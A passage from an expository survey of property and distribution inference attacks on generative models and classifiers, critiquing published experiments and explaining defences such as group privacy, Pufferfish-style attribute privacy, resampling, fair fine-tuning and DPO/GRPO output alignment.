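The ordinary GAN's low scores could be due to its poor images. The adaptive GAN, whose images are nearly as good as the diffusion model's at ε = 5 and ε = 1, is a fairer comparison, and it still leaks less than the diffusion model.

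The researchers explain the gap with a proven upper limit on how much one record can affect each kind of model. The limit is higher for diffusion models because their training heavily weights images with very little noise. But a higher limit does not prove that diffusion models leak more, and the same reasoning would predict a gap without differential privacy, where the measured AUCs are almost equal. The attacks also differ. The one on GANs uses the discriminator's scores, which an outsider normally cannot obtain, while the one on diffusion models uses a more elaborate statistical test. The result comes from only one simple dataset, so it is suggestive at best for a generator of faces.

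### Clusters of synthetic rows

Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, conclude more broadly that an attacker with only synthetic table rows can infer membership or approximate real records. They generate many synthetic rows, cluster similar ones, and take the most central row of each cluster. These central rows often lie very close to real training records. They report that, on census and bank data, about 45% to 60% of the central rows from two ordinary generators fell within a small fixed distance of a real record.

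The experiment does not support that conclusion. The centre of a cluster is by design a common kind of row, such as a married man of 40 with a full-time job, and real people like him exist both inside and outside the training set. The researchers trained every generator on the full dataset, so they had no held-out records to check whether the central rows were any closer to training records than to other people's. Golob and colleagues make that comparison for attribute guesses in their held-out test.

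*PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) treats a synthetic record as a likely leak only if it is improbably close to the training data compared with held-out data. It also accounts for close matches becoming more common by chance as the number of synthetic records grows. But the absence of a warning does not prove that a table is private, because the result depends on how the test measures distance.

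Mustaquim and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent. They state that on the census data, fewer than 10% of the central rows from PrivBayes, a differentially private generator, were within a distance of 0.1 of a real record. But in their table of distances, 90% of those rows are within 0.052. An attacker would also need the real records to tell which central rows are close to one.

### Copies as a guide to composition

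Copied passages are a poor guide to a training set's composition because they are not a random sample of it. Suppose someone fine-tuned a model on equal numbers of emails and web pages, and it copied them at Borkar and colleagues' rates. Out of a million passages, it would reproduce about 23,000 emails and 75 web pages. An attacker who counted only the copies would conclude that 99.7% of the training set was email. Counting ordinary generated texts would probably work much better, since it recovered most shares closely in the earlier experiments on mixed sources.

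Of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% mainly showed a recognisable person. This does not indicate how common such pictures were in the training data, because the researchers searched only the most duplicated images. An attacker may not even know the direction of the bias, since the copies will contain too few people from small groups if the model copies typical records first, and too many if it mostly copies outliers.

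A model that copies nothing can still reveal the composition of its training data. Bonnaire and colleagues' models produced good faces for a long time before any copies appeared, and Hu and Pang's estimates of the share of men became more accurate as the images improved. Stopping training in that period prevents copying but probably leaves the share of men easy to estimate. The estimate may become less reliable just before a model starts copying whole photographs, when Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' model produced too many faces with common features.

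A single copied record can reveal something about a dataset's composition that an inexact count would miss. Suppose that one of a hospital's 10,000 patients has a very rare disease. A count with an error of 100 records would not detect her. But if a generated record matches hers in every detail, including details that a generator could hardly have invented, then the training set contained at least one patient with the disease. Wang and colleagues' property existence attack looks for weaker evidence of this kind in samples that are not copies. Failure to extract a copy does not show that a record was absent from the training set. Nasr and colleagues failed to extract 10,000 unusual images from Stable Diffusion, although all of them were in its training set.

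## Protecting composition with noise and other defences

Removing duplicates, stopping training early and applying differential privacy all protect particular records, but none is designed to hide a dataset's composition. To publish a single count with differential privacy, a hospital can add Laplace noise, a random error with an average size of 1/ε records. At ε = 1 that is one record, or 0.01 percentage points for a hospital with 10,000 patients.

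### Group privacy

To hide the composition with differential privacy, the hospital has to protect large groups of records at once. Take a chain of datasets x₀, x₁, …, xₖ in which each differs from the one before in a single person's record. The guarantee applies at every step, so for a procedure K and any set S of possible releases,

Pr[K(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[K(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(2ε) · Pr[K(x₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ exp(kε) · Pr[K(xₖ) ∈ S]

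Changing k records can therefore change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(kε). This property is called group privacy.

Raising the share of patients with HIV from 30% to 50% means changing 2,000 records. At ε = 1 the permitted factor is exp(2,000), which has 869 digits, so the guarantee does not stop an attacker from telling the two shares apart. To reduce the factor to exp(1), or about 2.7, the hospital has to set ε to 1/2,000. The noise then has an average size of 2,000 records, or 20 percentage points. An attacker who knows the share is either 30% or 50%, and picks the one nearer the published figure, is right 70% of the time.

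The hospital would have to add the same noise to every other count, because group privacy protects against any change to any 2,000 records, not just changes in HIV status. More data would not reduce the noise below 20 percentage points, because the number of records to hide grows with the dataset.

### Disagreement over what to protect

Some researchers who developed differential privacy consider it a strength that population-level facts remain visible. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Nissim, Dwork and eight others, 2021) responds to a working paper about the 2020 US census by Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data, so they concluded that the new method might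 not protect everyone's privacy.

The ten signatories reply that such a prediction is not about the individual. It uses the relationship between surname, place and ethnicity in the population, and it would change if the person moved house or changed their name. They compare it to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who hears that Mr S smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer, but the studies that established the link did not violate his privacy. They write that counting such studies as a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

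Other researchers start from secrets that belong to an organisation or a group. Suri and Evans mention a fraud detection system that could reveal a company's volume of transactions. Zhang and colleagues mention a drug company that wants to keep its findings on a new drug's efficacy confidential, and Huang and colleagues are concerned with patient demographics and disease prevalence. Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, give the example of Lebanon, where the 1932 census revealed the population's religious make-up. This is so sensitive that the country has not held a national census since.

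The two sides disagree about what needs protecting, not about the mathematics. Suri and Evans write that most differentially private methods aim to protect individuals while publishing totals as accurately as possible, and Zhang and colleagues use the smoking example themselves. A hospital could accept both views, using differential privacy to protect individual patients and a separate defence to keep the proportion who have HIV confidential.

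### Measuring the leak in records

Suri and Evans measure a leak by asking how many records an attacker would have to draw from the training distribution to learn as much. If an attacker estimates a share α, the number is

n_leaked = α(1 − α) / squared error

which is the formula for sampling error solved for the number of records. An error of 3 percentage points on a share of 30% is worth 0.21/0.0009, or about 233 records. The attacks on GANs trained on CelebA, with an average error of 2.4 points, were worth roughly 400 records. Suri and Evans's own attacks on classifiers usually revealed much less. Estimates of the share of women behind an income classifier were worth about 9 records, although estimates for a classifier that predicts age from X-rays of hands were worth 269.

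For an attacker who has to choose between two shares, a smaller α₀ and a larger α₁, and is right with probability ω, the formula is

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(α₀/α₁, (1 − α₁)/(1 − α₀)))

The measure comes from an upper limit on how accurately anyone could choose between two possible shares after seeing a given number of records. Distinguishing a 20% share from a 50% share with 90% accuracy is equivalent to seeing only about two records, because the shares are so far apart.

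### Attribute privacy

Noise can be much smaller if the definition names the secret. Zhang and colleagues start from an earlier framework called Pufferfish. The owner lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and the distributions θ that the attacker may believe the data came from. For a random dataset X drawn from θ, and any pair of secrets s and s′ on the list, the release must satisfy

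Pr[K(X) ∈ S | s, θ] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[K(X) ∈ S | s′, θ] + δ

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record, whereas this definition compares all the datasets in which, say, 30% of the patients are men with all those in which 50% are.

Attribute privacy has two versions. Dataset attribute privacy protects a property of the actual records, such as the share of men among a hospital's patients. Distributional attribute privacy protects a parameter of the distribution the records are drawn from, such as the probability that a new patient is a man.

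For the dataset version, Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a statistic F with normally distributed noise of variance

σ² = (cΔ/ε)² − V, where c = √(2 · log(1.25/δ))

Δ is the largest difference in F's expected value between two secrets in a pair, and V is F's variance once the secret is fixed. If the result is zero or less, the owner can publish F exactly. The proof assumes that F is normally distributed once the secret is fixed, and the guarantee weakens the further that distribution is from normal.

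Suppose the hospital wants to publish its patients' average height without revealing whether 30% or 50% of them are men. If the men average 175 cm and the women 162 cm, the overall average is 2.6 cm higher with 50% men than with 30%. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, c is about 4.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of nearly 13 cm, so the published average would be useless. But many statistics have little to do with sex. If men and women differ on some measurement by less than about 1% of its standard deviation, the chance variation in an average over 10,000 patients already hides the share, and the hospital doesn't need to add noise.

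### Noise that depends on the distance between distributions

Chen and Ohrimenko use a closely related definition, distribution privacy, in which the owner lists pairs of distributions that an attacker must not be able to tell apart. They adapt the Wasserstein mechanism, which adds Laplace noise of average size W/ε to a single statistic. W is the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the statistic's distributions under the two members of a pair. One of the statistic's distributions can be turned into the other by moving probability between values, and W is the length of the longest move when the moves are chosen to make that length as short as possible.

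A single rare value can make W very large. In Chen and Ohrimenko's example, one distribution gives the values 1, 2, 3 and 100 probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To turn the first into the second, a probability of 0.1 has to move from 100 to 3, a distance of 97, while the rest moves by at most 1. Their approximate version ignores such exceptions, but its δ equals the probability ignored. In the example, the noise becomes 97 times smaller but δ is 0.1, which is far too large for real use.

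The approximate version has a simple form for a statistic that stays within a distance r of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Noise of average size

(difference in expected values + 2r) / ε

is then enough. The average height of 10,000 patients will almost never be more than half a centimetre from its expected value, so at ε = 1 the hospital needs noise of about 2.6 + 1 = 3.6 cm. Under group privacy, it would have to assume that any 2,000 patients could change in any way. If heights range from 120 to 220 cm, this could move the average by 20 cm, so the noise would have to be 20 cm.

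Chen and Ohrimenko also extend Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian method to releases of several statistics at once. They tested their mechanisms on census data and against a working property inference attack, modelling the census totals as normally distributed. The mechanisms made the attack less accurate and left the statistics much more useful than a group-privacy baseline did.

These methods protect published statistics, and extending them to trained models is difficult. *Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2024) points out that when an owner uses the same data repeatedly, as model training does, the Pufferfish guarantees for each use cannot always be combined into one for all of them. The paper gives a way around this for some convex problems, where the error has no misleading local minima, but neural networks are generally not convex. The guarantee also may not hold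 against an attacker whose beliefs are missing from the owner's list of distributions, but a list that includes too much requires so much noise that the release is useless.

### Rounding the secret

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, argue that making whole distributions indistinguishable hides more than necessary. If only the mean is secret, a method that must also hide differences in spread may need unlimited noise. They define the risk as the probability that the best possible attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen tolerance t:

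risk = max over attackers of Pr[|guess − secret| ≤ t]

They measure how much the defence distorts the data by the average distance values must move, in the worst case, to turn the original distribution into the released one.

Their quantization mechanism divides the possible values of the distribution's parameters into bins and releases data with the representative value of the bin that contains the true one. For example, a hospital might release data with 30% men whenever the true share is between 20% and 40%. If all the shares in that range are equally likely, an attacker trying to guess the true share to within 2 percentage points succeeds with probability 4/20, or 20%. The hospital has to change the sex in at most 10% of the records. Widening the bin lowers the attacker's chance of success but can distort the data more.

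Lin, Wang and colleagues prove that for several kinds of distribution and secret, the trade-off is usually within a factor of three of the best possible, as long as the bins are narrow compared with the full range. The analysis assumes that the data come from a known family of distributions and that the probability of each parameter value is known in advance. In tests on real data, rounding gave a better trade-off than the other mechanisms, but the researchers acknowledge that methods with different guarantees are hard to compare fairly. Their definition lets the attacker learn for certain which bin the share is in, which the Pufferfish definitions do not.

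### Resampling the training data

An owner can also change the composition of the data before training a model. Suppose a hospital has records of 7,000 women and 3,000 men. It can discard 4,000 of the women's records at random and train on the remaining 6,000. If the model then behaves like one trained on data that was balanced from the start, it cannot reveal that 70% of the original records were women's.

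*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared this defence with differential privacy on classifiers. The attacker trains one group of shadow models for each of two possible shares, then checks which group's predictions are closer to the target's. One share was always 50%, and the other ranged from 0% to 100%. The table shows average results for the share of women in the training data of a classifier that predicts income from census data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

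| Defence | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 77.0% | 69.3% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| Discarding records | 77.5% | 56.7% |
| Duplicating records | 77.3% | 51.9% |

Differential privacy failed to hide the dataset's composition when the attacker trained the shadow models with it too. The attack's accuracy rose to 86.4% at ε = 1 and 91.5% at ε = 0.12, higher than with no defence. The noise had seemed to help mainly because it made the target unlike the attacker's models. Owners often publish the value of ε that they used, so an attacker could easily copy their method.

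Resampling also worked on photographs of faces, where the attack's accuracy fell from 85% to 54%, and on X-rays of hands, where it fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. It reduced the classifier's overall accuracy only slightly, but for the X-rays it raised precision for some groups and lowered it for others, by as much as 20%.

An attacker who knows about the defence may be able to undo it. If they know that the hospital started with 10,000 records and kept 6,000 after balancing, they can work out that the smaller group had 3,000 people. Suri and colleagues tried using membership inference on records known to be in the original dataset to estimate how much data an owner had discarded, and concluded that current attacks are too weak for this.

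Duplicating records from the smaller group avoids discarding data, but it is riskier for a generative model than for a classifier because generators are more likely to copy duplicated records. To match 7,000 women, the hospital would have to use each man's record more than twice on average. Suri and colleagues found that classifiers revealed less about composition once they began to overfit, but training for longer to get this effect would make membership inference easier.

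### Fair fine-tuning

In June 2026, Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, proposed a defence for classifiers that are already trained. The owner trains the classifier further on the group missing from the original data, mixes in some of the original records so that it does not forget them, and penalises unequal treatment of the two groups. The penalty is based on equalised odds, which requires that among people with the same true outcome, the classifier says "yes" equally often in each group. Naidu states the bound

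attacker's advantage ≤ Δ_EO · W

where Δ_EO is the largest remaining difference between the groups' rates of "yes" and W measures how much the groups' shares differ between the two possible training sets. If the shares are 30% and 50% for every outcome, W is 0.2.

The proof limits how differently one finished classifier behaves on data from the two distributions, which does not establish protection against attackers in general. In Suri and Evans's game, the attacker has to distinguish classifiers trained on different data. For example, a lender's classifier trained on one dataset could approve 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, while one trained on the other dataset could approve 90% and 30%. If these rates were the same in both groups, both classifiers would satisfy equalised odds perfectly, but an attacker who knew this pattern could tell them apart from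 the approval rate alone.

The experiments measured the gap in accuracy between groups, which the simplest attacks use. The gap shrank in five of six settings. The largest improvement was for an income classifier, where the gap between men and women fell from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points. In the sixth setting, a classifier that predicts reoffending, the gap rose from 2.0 to 3.4 points. Naidu did not test attacks that use shadow models, the kind that defeated differential privacy.

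### Aligning a language model's output

Huang and colleagues' defence for language models changes the output of a finished model, so the owner can apply it without having the original data or retraining on it. It uses alignment methods, which developers normally use to make a model helpful or harmless. For the ChatDoctor dialogues, the target was a 50% share of women in the generated output, whatever their share in the original data.

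The first method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The owner generates several texts for each prompt and labels the patient's sex. If the model produces too few women, the owner pairs a text y⁺ about a woman, marked as preferred, with a text y⁻ about a man, marked as rejected. If it produces too many, the labels are reversed. For a prompt x, training then minimises the average of

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

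where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, π₀ is the original model's probability, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula rewards the model for making preferred texts more likely, and rejected texts less likely, than they were originally. The constant β controls how strongly training responds to these changes.

The second method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), measures the share again as the model changes. In each round the model generates 500 texts. Texts about the underrepresented sex get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If 70% of the texts are about women, the rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so each text about a man scores (1 − 0.3)/0.46, or about 1.5, and each text about a woman scores about −0.65. Training makes texts with positive scores more likely and stops once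 the share is within 3 points of 50%.

The table shows the average error of the two attacks on Llama-1, in percentage points, for true shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. A larger error means better protection, but always guessing 50% already gives an error of 13.3.

| Defence | Whole dialogue, counting | Whole dialogue, word frequency | Answer only, counting | Answer only, word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
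| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
| Discarding records before training | 13.9 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 21.0 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 28.8 |

In whole-dialogue mode, where the model learns from the patient's question as well as the doctor's answer, both alignment methods defeat simple counting. But the word-frequency attack still gets within 6.9 points after DPO and 8.2 after GRPO, much closer than a constant guess. Huang and colleagues expected that fixing the share of women would also fix the frequencies of words such as "her". That would be true if the wording of texts about women, and of texts about men, did not depend on the training data, but the attack's remaining accuracy suggests that it does.

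The error of 17.4 points for DPO is also weaker evidence of protection than it seems. If the output had always been exactly 50% women, the error would have been 13.3 points. The output was on average 4.3 points away from 50%, and the higher error suggests that it was usually on the opposite side of 50% from the training data. A model trained on 30% women would then produce slightly more than 50% women, and one trained on 70% slightly less. An attacker who knew this could try to infer from an output above 50% that women made up less than half of the training data, and vice versa.

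Discarding records before training was the only defence in the table that made both attacks no better than guessing without an obvious loss of quality. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, made the answers worse and does not work if users can set the temperature themselves. The main drawback of discarding records is that the owner has to retrain the model. Discarding also lowered accuracy on the medical calculation problems from 37.4% to 34.9%, while the alignment methods kept it near 37%.

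The alignment methods were weaker on prompts that the owner had not used for training. Huang and colleagues tried four such prompts: two close rewordings and two that described a scene, such as a patient walking into a clinic. The average error of the counting attack was 4.2 points with no defence, 11.7 with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO. For a prompt asking the model to imagine someone explaining their health concerns, the error after GRPO was only 4.6. After either defence, the frequency of "her" still had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true share of women. The correlation for "his" changed from −0.93 to +0.54 after DPO, which is further evidence of overshooting.

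In these tests, the attacker's shadow models had not gone through the same alignment. Suri and colleagues' results with differential privacy suggest that an attacker who applied the same defence to the shadow models might do better.

### Other properties in the same output

All these practical defences require the owner to choose which properties to hide. Huang and colleagues also tried to move the output shares of digestive and mental disorders to 5% simultaneously. The true share of digestive disorders was 12.7%, and the attacker's error rose from 0.8 points to 4.1 with DPO and 4.9 with GRPO. But the true share of mental disorders was 5.1%, already close to the target, so alignment reduced the attacker's error from 2.9 points to 0.6 and 1.3 respectively.

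Resampling for several properties quickly shrinks the dataset. Three yes-or-no properties have eight combinations. If the rarest combination has 100 people, an owner who balances all eight by discarding records can keep only 800 records.

Even after a data owner balances a property, other properties may reveal its original proportions. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing a sensitive column is not enough, because other columns may be correlated with it. Suppose a maternity hospital balances its records so that half the patients are men, then trains a generator on them. If most of the women in the output are pregnant, an outsider can guess what kind of hospital it is and that most of its patients were women. To prevent this, the hospital would also have to change how common pregnancy is among the women, and the model would then misrepresent its patients.
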